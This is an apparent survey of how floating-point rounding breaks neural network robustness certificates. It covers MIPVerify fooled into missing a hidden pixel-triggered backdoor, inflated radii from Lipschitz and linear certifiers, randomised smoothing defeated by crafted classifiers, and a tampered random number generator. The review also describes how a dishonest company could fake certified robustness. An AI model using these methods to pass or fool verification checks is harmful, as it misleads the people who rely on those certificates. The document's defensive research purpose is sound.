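Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that the solver's arithmetic can make a verifier miss a much larger violation. Their network has a neuron whose highest value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is a number such as 2^54. The deployed program adds the 1 last and gets the correct answer, 1. A solver that adds the 1 to ω first loses it to rounding and gets 0. They tested MIPVerify on 8,500 versions of the network with three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), and every run wrongly reported that no adversarial example existed. They then used this neuron to switch on a backdoor in an MNIST classifier, so that raising the top-left pixel above 0.05 changes each predicted digit to the next one. MIPVerify, running with Gurobi, reported adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images, the same as without the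 backdoor. The correct figure was 100%. The large weights are easy to spot, but spreading ω over 20 or 50 layers hid them, and the attack still almost always worked. As a defence, Zombori and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to one part in 10^9, which disables the backdoor about half the time. In a test where the backdoor still worked after this change, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the images.

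### Other verifiers with the same weakness

Zombori and colleagues also ran preliminary tests of other complete verifiers on the backdoored classifier. Neurify wrongly certified all 1,000 test images as safe, but a programming error may have contributed, because some of its bounds were infinite or NaN. Nnenum, which tracks sets of possible neuron values geometrically, wrongly certified 180 of 980 images as safe and could not decide the rest.

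RefinePoly made the same mistake on 33 of 980 images. It combines a MILP solver with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method that its developers describe as sound for floating-point arithmetic, so the solver is the likely source of the error. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals, did not make the mistake on the simple version of the network and could not read the convolutional one. Zombori and colleagues still suspect that an attack designed for ReluVal would succeed, because ReluVal widens its intervals by a fixed constant regardless of the size of the rounding error.

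More recent tools use the same components. The verifier in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) still encodes each ReLU with one binary variable and four constraints, and α,β-CROWN has a MILP option for smaller networks. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot warn that even tools with directed rounding typically call a MILP solver to achieve completeness, which may make them unsound again. In their 2026 tests, several current verifiers returned unsound results.

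## Can rounding alone make a certified radius too large?

The false certificates in the previous section came partly from solver tolerances. Many certifiers use no solver and compute the certified radius from a short formula. Any error in that radius comes from rounding, unless the code has a bug.

### The radius of a linear classifier

A linear classifier with weights w and bias b computes the score w·x + b. It picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form a flat boundary, and the distance from x to that boundary is

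R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the weights. In exact arithmetic this is the largest distance within which no perturbation changes the class. A program can round the score, the norm and the quotient, and each of these roundings can push the radius up. For example, suppose w = (1, 1), b = −128 and x = (128, 2.75), and the certifier computes in bfloat16:

| Quantity | Exact value | Computed value | What happens |
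|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.75 | 3 | 128 + 2.75 rounds up to 131 |
| Norm | 1.41421... | 1.4140625 | √2 rounds down |
| Radius | 1.9445... | 2.125 | 3 / 1.4140625 = 2.1215... rounds up |

The input (126.5, 1.25) lies 2.1213 from x, inside the computed radius, but its exact score is −0.25. A float32 classifier computes this score without error and picks the other class, so the certificate is false.

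Most of the error comes from the score. Subtracting 128 cancels the leading digits but leaves the rounding error, which is large relative to the difference. If 2.75 were replaced with 2.25, the sum would round down and the computed radius would be too small, which is safe.

### Searching between the true radius and the computed one

In double precision, the gap between the two radii is usually tiny, and an attacker has to find an adversarial example inside it. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) showed that this is often possible. Its attack moves from x towards the boundary by the shortest route, which is the direction of w for a linear classifier, and stops at the computed radius. It then samples nearby perturbations by shifting each coordinate up or down by at most two floating-point numbers, and runs the classifier on each one.

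The length of a perturbation is also an ℓ2 norm, so computing it can introduce rounding error too. Jin and colleagues therefore used two threat models. In the weak model, an attack succeeds if the length computed in ordinary floating point is no larger than the certified radius, so it may succeed only because the program underestimated the length. In the strong model, an attack succeeds only if a rigorous upper bound on the true length is no larger than the radius.

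| Target | Success rate, weak model | Success rate, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear support vector machines, MNIST | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron, certified by β-CROWN, MNIST | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons, certified by MILP, MNIST | 15.83% | not tested |

For the first row, Jin and colleagues drew weights, biases and inputs at random between −1 and 1, and attacked 10,000 classifiers for each number of inputs up to 100. The success rate rose with the number of inputs and then levelled off, in both single and double precision. Close estimates of the true radius showed that rounding had made the computed radius too large in about half the cases, which explains why the success rate had a ceiling of 50%.

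Each support vector machine is a linear classifier trained to tell apart one of the 45 pairs of digits. The attack succeeded against 44 of them in the weak model and 11 in the strong one. This drop suggests that most of the weak-model successes depended on rounding in the perturbation's length. In one weak-model example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the computed length of the adversarial perturbation was 333.6087764918924.

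A ReLU network is linear around any given input, but the shortest direction to a class change can vary from one linear piece to the next. The attack therefore finds the best direction for the current piece, takes a step of length 10^-5 and repeats until the class changes. Jin and colleagues then ran a verifier on the original image at the distance travelled. The MILP verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images. On a second network, whose hidden weights and biases they kept nonnegative, it wrongly certified 5,108 of 8,406. Every ReLU in that network is on, so the same direction stays correct all the way to the boundary. The MILP verifier used Gurobi, so solver tolerances may account for some of these failures.

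Jia and Rinard fixed the radius and dimmed the image until it reached the limit of what could be certified. Jin and colleagues kept the natural image and chose a radius that extended just past the boundary. Such cases rarely arise by chance when a user sets one radius in advance. But a certifier that returns the largest radius it can for each input, as the linear formula does, always produces a case at the limit of what it can certify.

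### Why subtracting a constant is not enough

Many of these errors appear only around the 13th decimal place, but the error grows with the size of the numbers and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues therefore reject subtracting a small safety margin, such as 0.1, from every radius. If x and b in the bfloat16 example are 1,024 times larger, every rounding error in the score grows by the same factor, and the computed radius is 2,176 when the true one is about 1,991.

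Their own example has weights of 3.3 × 10^-9, with inputs and a bias of 3.3 × 10^9. With up to 1,000 inputs, the error in the radius reaches about 1,000. The relative error is tiny because the radius is above 10^16, but subtracting 0.1 is not enough to cover the absolute error.

Subtracting a percentage isn't safe either, because the score can lose almost all its correct digits. With x = (128, 0.625) in the bfloat16 example, the computed score is 1 instead of 0.625, which is 60% too high. A fixed margin can also be wasteful. Subtracting 0.1 would remove most of the 0.141 radius of one CIFAR10 certificate discussed below.

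Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic with directed rounding. The certifier evaluates the formula with an interval in place of each number and reports the lower end of the result. In the bfloat16 example, the score lies in [2, 3] and the norm in [1.4140625, 1.421875]. The radius therefore lies in [1.40625, 2.125], and the certifier reports 1.40625, which is safe but well below the true radius of 1.9445. In double precision the loss would usually be negligible.

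When they applied this repair to the random linear classifiers, the attack's success rate fell to 0% in both threat models. They give no running times, but each operation has to produce two end points instead of one result. They left applying the method to neural network verifiers for future work. Their theorem covers rounding in the radius calculation, but the classifier can still round differently at another input, and in a deep network that error passes through many layers.

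### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

A similar formula gives a radius for a deep network. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, the limit on how fast an output can change. Suppose the predicted class leads class j by a margin m_j at the input x, and this margin has the Lipschitz constant L_j. The certifier accepts a radius ε if

m_j > L_j ε for every other class j.

For a linear classifier, L is ‖w‖, and the formula above gives the largest radius. For a ReLU network, the certifier computes L_j by multiplying together the operator norms of the hidden layers and the ℓ2 norm of the difference between the two classes' weights in the last layer. A layer's operator norm is the most that its weight matrix can stretch a vector. If rounding makes L_j too small, the radius comes out too large.

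*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports an extreme case in the certifier of Leino and colleagues, who introduced this approach. The test network has one input and two weights, about 1.2 × 10^-38 and −1.2 × 10^-38. The correct Lipschitz constant is about 2.4 × 10^-38, but the certifier computed 0 and accepted every output at every radius.

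Tobler and colleagues found that a programming error could cause even worse errors in certification. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10^-9 to the length of a vector before dividing by it, which made L too small when the weights were small. They exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of an MNIST classifier and doubling those in the next. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but the researchers found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

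### What the formally verified certifier covers

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier proves that code meets its specification. The new certifier computes with exact fractions, which removes floating-point error from its own arithmetic. The earlier certifier estimated operator norms by power iteration, which approaches the norm from below and so gives an unsafe value whenever it stops early. The new one uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. To keep the fractions manageable, the new certifier cuts numbers off after 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error.

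The safe bounds are almost as tight as the unsafe ones. At a radius of 0.3, the new certifier accepted 95.74% of the MNIST test images and the old one 95.76%. The slowest step is calculating the Lipschitz constants, which is done once per network and took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR10 network. After that, each output takes about 8 milliseconds to certify.

The proof covers the code that computes the Lipschitz constants and the code that checks the margins, and takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms. It applies only to fully connected ReLU networks without biases. It does not cover rounding in the network itself, because the specification describes the network in real arithmetic.

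### Counterexamples to a verified certificate

Murray asked whether the caution in Lipschitz certificates might make up for this last omission. A Lipschitz constant must hold for the fastest change anywhere, so it usually overstates the change around a particular input. Suppose the margin can change at a rate of at most 1 near x, but L is 2. At a radius of 0.3, the certificate has at least 0.3 of margin to spare, far more than a rounding error of 10^-6. At a radius of 10^-7, it may have only 10^-7 to spare, so the same rounding error can reverse the result.

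Murray's search for counterexamples exploits inputs of this kind. It starts from a test image, finds a direction that leads to another class, and uses binary search to locate the point where the deployed network's predicted class changes. It then looks for the furthest input that the verified certifier still accepts at a radius reaching past that point. For each of the MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) and CIFAR10 networks, the search produced 30 counterexamples in each of float16, float32 and float64. Murray checked every one in exact arithmetic. The float32 radii were far too small to matter for image recognition, but lower precision produced larger radii.

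An attacker who chooses the network's biases can produce counterexamples at ordinary radii. Murray added 10^6 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and chose output biases that cancel this in exact arithmetic. Biases don't affect a Lipschitz constant, so the certifier's constants remain valid for the real-valued network. But float32 numbers near 10^6 are 0.0625 apart, so the deployed network loses most of the detail in that layer. Murray did the same to the other two networks with biases of 3 × 10^6 and 4 × 10^6. Starting from certified test images and considering only images with ordinary 8-bit pixels, a search refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three networks, at their standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141.

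### Restoring the guarantee

Murray restores the guarantee by requiring a larger margin. If m̂_j is the margin that the deployed network computes at x, the condition becomes

m̂_j − L_j ε − E_centre − E_region > 0 for every other class j.

The two new terms, E_centre and E_region, bound the rounding error in the margin. E_centre bounds the difference between the deployed and real margins at x. The Lipschitz constant limits how far the real margin can fall between x and any other input in the region, and E_region bounds the difference between the real and deployed margins at that other input. For example, if m̂_j is 0.5 and L_j ε is 0.3, the certificate holds when each error bound is 0.05 but not when each is 0.11.

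The theorem also requires that, throughout the region, no layer overflows and L_j is valid. The weights and biases must be finite numbers in the deployed format, and the activation function must be computed without rounding, as ReLU is. Murray formalised the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant.

The error bounds use the worst case at each step and grow layer by layer. Before deployment, a user can tighten them by also running the network in float64 at x, the centre of the region. The difference between the two runs, plus a small bound on the float64 error, replaces the worst-case error at x. The magnitudes of the float64 run's intermediate values also tighten the bounds for the rest of the region.

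Murray evaluated the method by verified robust accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier accepts. EMNIST extends MNIST with handwritten letters.

| Network (float32) | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case bounds | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
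| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The certifier rejected all the counterexamples. It takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. Murray also computed the operator norms in float64 with a tracked error bound instead of exact fractions, which cut that calculation for CIFAR10 from many hours to about 20 seconds.

The poor result on CIFAR10 is due to its inputs. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difference. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the Lipschitz term grows with the radius. The input bound is 207 times the radius for CIFAR10 and 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the allowance for rounding on CIFAR10 is slightly larger than the Lipschitz term.

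Murray also compared the method with a GPU version of DeepPoly that accounts for rounding. The comparison favoured DeepPoly by checking a smaller region for it and undercounting its float32 rounding error. DeepPoly's verified robust accuracy still fell from 41.26% to 3.00% on CIFAR10 and from 49.43% to 17.49% on Fashion MNIST, although on MNIST it fell by less than half a percentage point.

In float64, Murray's certifier accepted the same images as one that ignores rounding. In float16, it accepted none of the standard test images, because the worst-case bounds are too loose unless a layer's number of inputs times the unit roundoff is far below 1. For the first layer of the CIFAR10 network, that product is 3,072 × 2^-11, or 1.5.

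How a runtime handles very small numbers also matters. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces some of them with zero in float32 and float64, which the standard error model does not allow for. Murray therefore ran the experiments on other software and also showed that slightly larger error constants would account for this.

### Is rounding a minor problem for Lipschitz networks?

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, argued that the rounding error is probably small in networks built for this kind of certificate. They estimated it at about 10^-8 per layer in single precision. These networks have small Lipschitz constants, so later layers should not magnify the error much, and a program could track it as the network runs. Voráček and Hein acknowledged that they could not quantify the error for every such network.

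Murray's results mostly support them for networks trained in the usual way and run in float32. The natural counterexamples have negligible radii, and on MNIST, fully allowing for rounding loses only 0.09 percentage points when the user takes float64 measurements. However, tracking the error can lose more than Voráček and Hein suggest. On CIFAR10 the loss is 8.4 points even with those measurements, although much of it comes from loose bounds rather than actual errors.

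The estimate also assumes that the values inside the network are of ordinary size. Rounding error grows with the size of the value, so a single float32 operation can introduce an error of 0.03 in a value near 10^6. A network can have a small Lipschitz constant and still have large intermediate values, so a user who receives a network from an untrusted source can't rely on its Lipschitz constant to keep rounding errors small.

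## Why does randomised smoothing fail in floating point, and how is it repaired?

Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, which gives a certified radius for any classifier, however large. In 2019 it was the only certified defence that researchers had made work on ImageNet, a set of large photographs in 1,000 classes. The proof assumes exactly Gaussian noise, but a computer can only approximate such noise, and it rounds the result when it adds the noise to an image.

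### From noisy votes to a radius

Smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. The noise ε adds an independent Gaussian value to each pixel, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f picks most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c).

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the certificate that most later work uses. Suppose f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2. Then g predicts A at every input closer to x, in the ℓ2 norm, than

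R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p.

The proof considers the worst base classifier f consistent with p. Moving the input from x to x + δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by δ. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the shift moves the cloud straight towards the other class. The probability of A then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. The argument requires the clouds around nearby inputs to overlap, so that if noise around x often lands in some region, noise around a nearby input lands there fairly often too.

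Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then counts that class's votes among 100,000 fresh copies. From the count it calculates a lower confidence bound on p that has at most a 0.001 probability of being too high. If the bound is above 1/2, the program puts it into the formula for R; otherwise it abstains.

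The usual bound is Clopper–Pearson, which comes from the exact binomial distribution. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler but looser bound. For 100,000 votes and a failure probability of 0.001, Hoeffding's bound is the share of votes minus √(ln 1000 / 200,000), or about 0.0059. If 90,000 copies vote for A, the bound is 0.8941. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.8941), or about 0.62. A unanimous vote gives a radius of 1.26 with Hoeffding's bound and 1.9 with Clopper–Pearson.

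The theorem holds for any f, so f can be the deployed network, including its rounding errors. But the votes must be independent. Voráček and Hein point out that a classifier returning 0 for its first million calls and 1 afterwards would produce false certificates. The rounding that can invalidate a certificate happens before the network runs, when the program draws the noise and adds it to the input.

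### A one-line classifier with a false certificate

Voráček and Hein demonstrated the problem with a base classifier that takes a single number x. It returns 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise, where a is 210/255, a fairly bright pixel. In exact arithmetic the equation always holds. In floating point, it tests whether x could be the result of adding noise to a.

A bfloat16 example with a = 1.5 shows why. If x is 0.125, then x − a is −1.375, which bfloat16 represents exactly, and adding 1.5 gives 0.125 again. The next bfloat16 number is 0.1259765625. Subtracting 1.5 gives −1.3740234375, which rounds to −1.375, so adding 1.5 gives 0.125 and the test fails. Bfloat16 numbers between 1 and 2 are eight times as far apart as those just above 0.125. To reach this range from 1.5, the noise must be about −1.37, so the sum can reach only every eighth number, and the others fail the test. Noise around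 0 can reach all of them, because 0 plus the noise is the noise.

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, every noisy copy of 210/255 passed the test. By Hoeffding's bound, the smoothed classifier should therefore return 1 everywhere within 1.26 of 210/255. But at the input 0, which is only 0.82 away, just 46% of the noisy copies passed, so the smoothed classifier returns 0. Chance can't explain this, because 46% is about 25 standard errors below one half.

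### Why the overlap disappears

In exact arithmetic, adding Gaussian noise to any input can produce any number, but in floating point the set of numbers it can produce can depend on the input. A base classifier can then tell two inputs apart by the last digits of their noisy values.

For a single pixel, the two sets may still share most of their values. With σ = 1, Voráček and Hein found that for each pixel value of at least 5/255 there is another value, at most 2/255 away, such that a noisy copy of the first has less than a 99% chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If half of them are at least 5/255 and each of those is changed in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original image is also a possible noisy copy of the altered image is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 × 10^-7.

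With exact Gaussian noise, the distributions of noisy copies of the two images would overlap by more than 80%. In floating point, the chance that any of 100,000 noisy copies could have come from both images is about 2%. Without assumptions about the base classifier, the votes at one image therefore carry almost no information about the votes at the other.

### False certificates for images

To attack whole images, Voráček and Hein applied the test to every pixel, each with its own constant a, and returned 1 only if every pixel passed. With σ = 1, the smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 3.81 around the image that supplies the constants. They brightened each CIFAR10 test image by 1/255 at 512 random positions, a change of less than 0.09 in the ℓ2 norm, and the vote for class 1 fell to 20% or less for every image.

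They used this test to build a classifier for 1,000 CIFAR10 test images, with the ten classes merged into two groups. The classifier stores all 1,000 images and checks whether a noisy input could be one of them with noise added. If so, it returns that image's group. Otherwise, it picks the group based on whether the first pixel value is above 127/255. In their Proposition 4.1, smoothing certifies the correct answer for all 1,000 images at a radius of 3, but every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The same perturbation works for every image in a group. It changes the first value by 240/255, up for one group and down for the other, and lowers every other value by 1/255. The small changes stop the noisy input from matching a stored image, and the large change then determines the group.

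Such a test needs only ordinary linear layers and ReLUs. A dishonest company could combine it with a normal network to fake robustness on a test set it knows in advance. The combined classifier would use the stored images when the input is one of them and the normal network for everything else. The trick works if every step runs in single precision or every step runs in double precision, but would probably fail if a program mixed the two.

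No one has given such a demonstration for a network trained in the usual way. Jin and colleagues, whose attacks on deterministic radii the previous section described, also reported attacks on smoothing, but Voráček and Hein could not reproduce them. They objected that the attack appeared to count a simple majority for the wrong class as success, although such a majority can occur by chance in a finite sample. They also objected that the attack tried many perturbations in turn, which makes a chance majority likely eventually.

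### The same flaw in differential privacy

Smoothing's first robustness guarantees came from differential privacy, a way of answering questions about a database without revealing anyone's record. It adds random noise to each answer, so adding or removing one person barely changes the distribution of answers. Mironov (2012) showed in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* that noise generated in floating point can break this guarantee too.

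The standard noise for a count has a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with exponential tails. To sample it, a program usually draws a uniform random number U, computes λ ln U and gives the result a random sign, where λ sets the amount of noise. In floating point, this procedure skips some numbers and produces others too often. In one of Mironov's examples, λ is 3 and the true count is either 0 or 1. The noisy answer 1.5 + 2 × 2^-52 can then only come from a count of 1, and 1.5 + 3 × 2^-52 only from a count of 0.

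More noise did not solve the problem. With λ = 10^6, one answer should have changed an attacker's odds by about one part in a million, but almost 40% of the time it ruled out one of two neighbouring databases. Mironov used this to reconstruct a database of 18,000 records with fewer than 1,000 queries.

Both guarantees fail because they assume that neighbouring inputs have similar distributions of noisy results, but rounding gives those inputs different sets of possible results. The privacy attack also exploits gaps that the Laplace sampler creates, while the one-line classifier exploits only the rounding in the addition.

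Mironov also showed that rounding the noise before adding it does not fix the problem. If a program rounds the noise to a multiple of 2^-32 and two true answers differ by 2^-33, the noisy answers have no values in common, which is worse than without rounding. Mironov proved that a carefully designed method of rounding after the addition does work. Rounding the noise first is safe only if the inputs lie on the same grid, as the pixel values of an ordinary digital image do.

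### How the repair works

Voráček and Hein first considered treating the rounding error as a tiny attack on every noisy copy and counting a vote only if no such error could change it. That would require proving the base classifier robust at each copy. The simplest tool is a bound on the global Lipschitz constant, but for the deep networks common in smoothing these bounds range from about 10^30 to 10^130, too large to be useful even against errors of 10^-8. Voráček and Hein also considered rounding each noisy image to a coarse grid, which usually removes the error, but the program would still draw its Gaussian noise using floating-point operations with uncontrolled errors.

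Their solution avoids drawing Gaussian noise. It starts from an image whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. They round each noisy pixel to the nearest whole number and clip extreme values before passing the image to the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows any base classifier, including one that begins by rounding, so the certificate still holds for exact Gaussian noise.

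After rounding, each noisy pixel can take only a few thousand values. The probability of each value is the area under the Gaussian curve within half a unit of it. The program can therefore sample the rounded noise directly from these probabilities.

The program samples the rounded Gaussian noise using uniform random integers, which it can build from fair coin flips. Suppose σ is 1 and the program draws a whole number from 0 to 999. Rounded Gaussian noise is −1 or less with probability 0.3085, and 0 or less with probability 0.6915. The integers from 309 to 690 therefore give a noise value of 0. The integers 308 and 691 each cover a range of probabilities that contains one of these thresholds, so the program can't assign either integer to a single noise value. In practice, the program uses 64-bit integers and computes the thresholds in advance with arbitrary-precision arithmetic.

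The program then adds the noise to the pixel. Both are small whole numbers, so the sum is exact, and the same thresholds work for every pixel value. Adding noise to any image can now produce every point on the grid, which restores the overlap the proof needs.

The network classifies these copies, and the program calculates the confidence bound and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) as before. The only adjustment is for draws that land on a threshold. The program can count such a copy as a vote against the winning class, or add the chance of such a draw to the failure probability. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image, that chance is less than four in a million. The program still computes the radius in floating point, so a strict implementation would also need to round it down.

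The guarantee requires fair, independent coin flips and whole-number inputs. For other inputs, the program can first round the input to the nearest grid point, then subtract the distance moved from the certified radius. On a grid with steps of 1/1000, this reduces the radius by at most 0.028 for a CIFAR10-sized image. The guarantee applies only to the repaired smoothed classifier, so the deployed system must use the same rounding step and the same noise.

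### What the repair costs

The thresholds take about four to six minutes to compute, once for each noise level. After that, the running time depends on whether the program reuses its noise. Voráček and Hein measured these times per image on one graphics processor:

| Dataset | Standard smoothing | Repaired, same noise for all images | Repaired, new noise for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, 100,000 copies | 9.82 s | 9.87 s | 31.70 s |
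| ImageNet, 10,000 copies | 8.65 s | 8.67 s | 129 s |

When noise is reused across images, each certificate still has the same small chance of being false. But the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise samples could make many certificates false at once.

The repair removes the false certificates described above. The one-line classifier now gets a radius of 0.6 around 210/255, which is too small to reach 0. Results for ordinary networks hardly change. On 500 CIFAR10 images with σ = 0.5, the original and repaired methods both certified 50.2% at a radius of 0.5 and 33.8% at a radius of 1. Across three sets of CIFAR10 networks, the largest difference was one percentage point, in favour of the repaired method. Differences this small are expected from random sampling alone.

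### Smoothing with integers only

Networks on phones and other small devices often use integer arithmetic, which avoids floating-point rounding. *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2021) presents a form of smoothing for such networks. On a desktop processor, this method took 55.8 seconds per CIFAR10 image instead of 194.4, with similar certified accuracy.

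Lin and colleagues use noise with a discrete Gaussian distribution, in which the probability of each whole number k is proportional to exp(−k²/2σ²). For σ = 1, the probability of 0 is 0.399 under this distribution and 0.383 under a rounded Gaussian. The difference is small, but Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers only rounded Gaussian noise, so the discrete Gaussian needs its own proof. Lin and colleagues had rejected rounding because they thought its error would be hard to calibrate. The precomputed thresholds solve that problem.

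Voráček and Hein could not verify Lin and colleagues' proof. The proof replaces Φ⁻¹ with the corresponding function for the discrete Gaussian, a step function that gives the same value for many different probabilities. One line of the proof requires each of those probabilities to equal the probability of the same set, which is impossible. The method can also certify only certain radii. With σ = 1, it can return 1 or 2 but nothing in between, although changing two pixels by one unit each gives a perturbation of length √2. Integer arithmetic removes the rounding errors but does not by itself make the certificate sound.

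### The quality of the random numbers

Both methods also need good random numbers. Most programs use a pseudo-random generator, which computes a sequence from a starting value. Voráček and Hein recommend a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient test can reliably distinguish from true randomness. A base classifier is itself an efficient test, so its share of votes should be almost the same as with truly random numbers. In their experiments, they assumed that PyTorch's random integers were good enough. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, note that PyTorch's generator, Philox, is based on a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed.

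Dahiya and colleagues studied attacks that tamper with the random number generator. They modified PCG64, NumPy's default, and certified 500 CIFAR10 images with σ = 0.25. In the most effective attack, the modified generator changed a single bit to make all the noise positive. This increased the certified radius by more than half for 28% of the images whose predicted class stayed the same.

The largest increase in certified radius was 81-fold, but it started from a very small radius. With 10,000 samples, the certified radius can't exceed about 0.8, so that image's original radius must have been below 0.01.

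Milder attacks had smaller effects but were harder to detect. One pulled some of the noise towards zero and increased the radius by up to six times, yet passed a standard test for Gaussian noise on 5,000 samples. The randomness tests of the US standards institute NIST detected it only on sequences of more than 100,000 bits, although NIST's recommended minimum for the tests that detected it is 100 bits.

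These attacks don't rely on rounding, and the repair would not stop them. Exact thresholds turn uniform integers into the right noise, but they can't correct integers that an attacker has already biased.

### Use of the repair since 2025

There is little sign that the repair has become standard. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026), for example, starts from Cohen and colleagues' certificate for continuous Gaussian noise. It studies a failure that does not depend on rounding, which occurs when a system discards some noisy copies and applies the usual formula to the vote among the rest. In one example, this gives a radius of 0.19 even though the class changes only 0.1 away.

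Other recent work builds on the same certificate. For example, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level between inputs, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to make certification faster. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) examines soundness, but for noise that depends on the input.

A formula for continuous noise does not determine how a program draws its samples, so users have to check their library's code. Changing that code can be easy. For their simplest repair, Voráček and Hein changed two lines of an existing smoothing program and added one class. The repaired program took 10.47 seconds per CIFAR10 image, compared with 9.82 for the original.

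## How large can a network's rounding error be?

Randomised smoothing does not have to account for rounding inside the network, but most other certificates need a bound on how much rounding can change any score. Testing covers only the inputs tried, so the bound has to come from analysing the arithmetic.

### The bound for one neuron

A neuron with n inputs computes s = w1x1 + … + wnxn. The program rounds each product once and rounds again after each of the n − 1 additions. Each rounding multiplies the current value by 1 + δ, with |δ| ≤ u. A product passes through at most n − 1 additions, so it collects at most n such factors, and the computed sum is

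ŝ = w1x1(1 + θ1) + … + wnxn(1 + θn).

Each θ is at most (1 + u)^n − 1 in size. If nu is below 1, this is no larger than γ_n = nu / (1 − nu), so

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ_n (|w1x1| + … + |wnxn|).

The proof depends only on the number of roundings, so the bound holds for every summation order. Some orders allow a smaller bound. If 1,024 products are added in pairs, then the results are added in pairs, and so on, each product goes through only 10 additions, and γ_11 replaces γ_1024. A bias counts as one more product, with an input of 1.

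The bound assumes that nothing overflows or underflows. Murray allows for underflow by simply adding an absolute error of about 2^-150 per product in float32. Overflow needs a separate check, in which Murray's method uses the error bound from each layer to prove that no sum in the next layer can overflow.

The bound also requires the program to add up the products w_i x_i themselves, which Winograd and Fourier-transform convolutions don't do. With pixels 0, 0, 1 and weights 1, 256, 0, every product w_i x_i is zero, so the bound is zero too. But in bfloat16, the Winograd algorithm given earlier rounds 1 + 256 to 256 and returns −0.5.

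The bound on a dot product's rounding error is proportional to the sum of its terms' absolute values, which can be far larger than the result. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) points out that the relative error can be arbitrarily large when the terms cancel. The dot product's condition number is the sum of the terms' absolute values divided by the absolute value of the result, which is 513 for 1 + 256 − 256.

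### From one layer to the next

Suppose a digit classifier without biases runs in float32. It takes 784 pixel values between 0 and 1 as input and has one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons. In absolute value, the hidden neurons' weights are at most 0.05 and the output weights are at most 0.1.

In the first layer, the absolute values of a neuron's products add up to at most 784 × 0.05 = 39.2. Since γ_784 is about 4.67 × 10^-5, the rounding error is at most about 0.0018. ReLU doesn't increase this error, because it doesn't round and never moves two numbers further apart.

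The second layer inherits the hidden neurons' errors and adds its own. If v_j is an output weight, e_j the error bound for hidden neuron j and ĥ_j that neuron's computed output, the error in a score is at most

|v1|e1 + … + |v100|e100 + γ_100 (|v1ĥ1| + … + |v100ĥ100|).

The inherited part is at most 100 × 0.1 × 0.0018, or about 0.018, and the new part about 0.002. Each score is therefore within 0.021 of its real value, so rounding cannot reverse a real margin above 0.042.

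Doubling the number of pixels, with the same limit on the weights, doubles both γ_n and the sum it multiplies, so the first layer's error bound quadruples. Each further layer like the second multiplies the error from earlier layers by 10. Doubling every weight in both layers quadruples the error bound, but this is harmless in a network without biases because the margin quadruples too. Large values are dangerous when they cancel, as in the networks to which Murray added huge biases.

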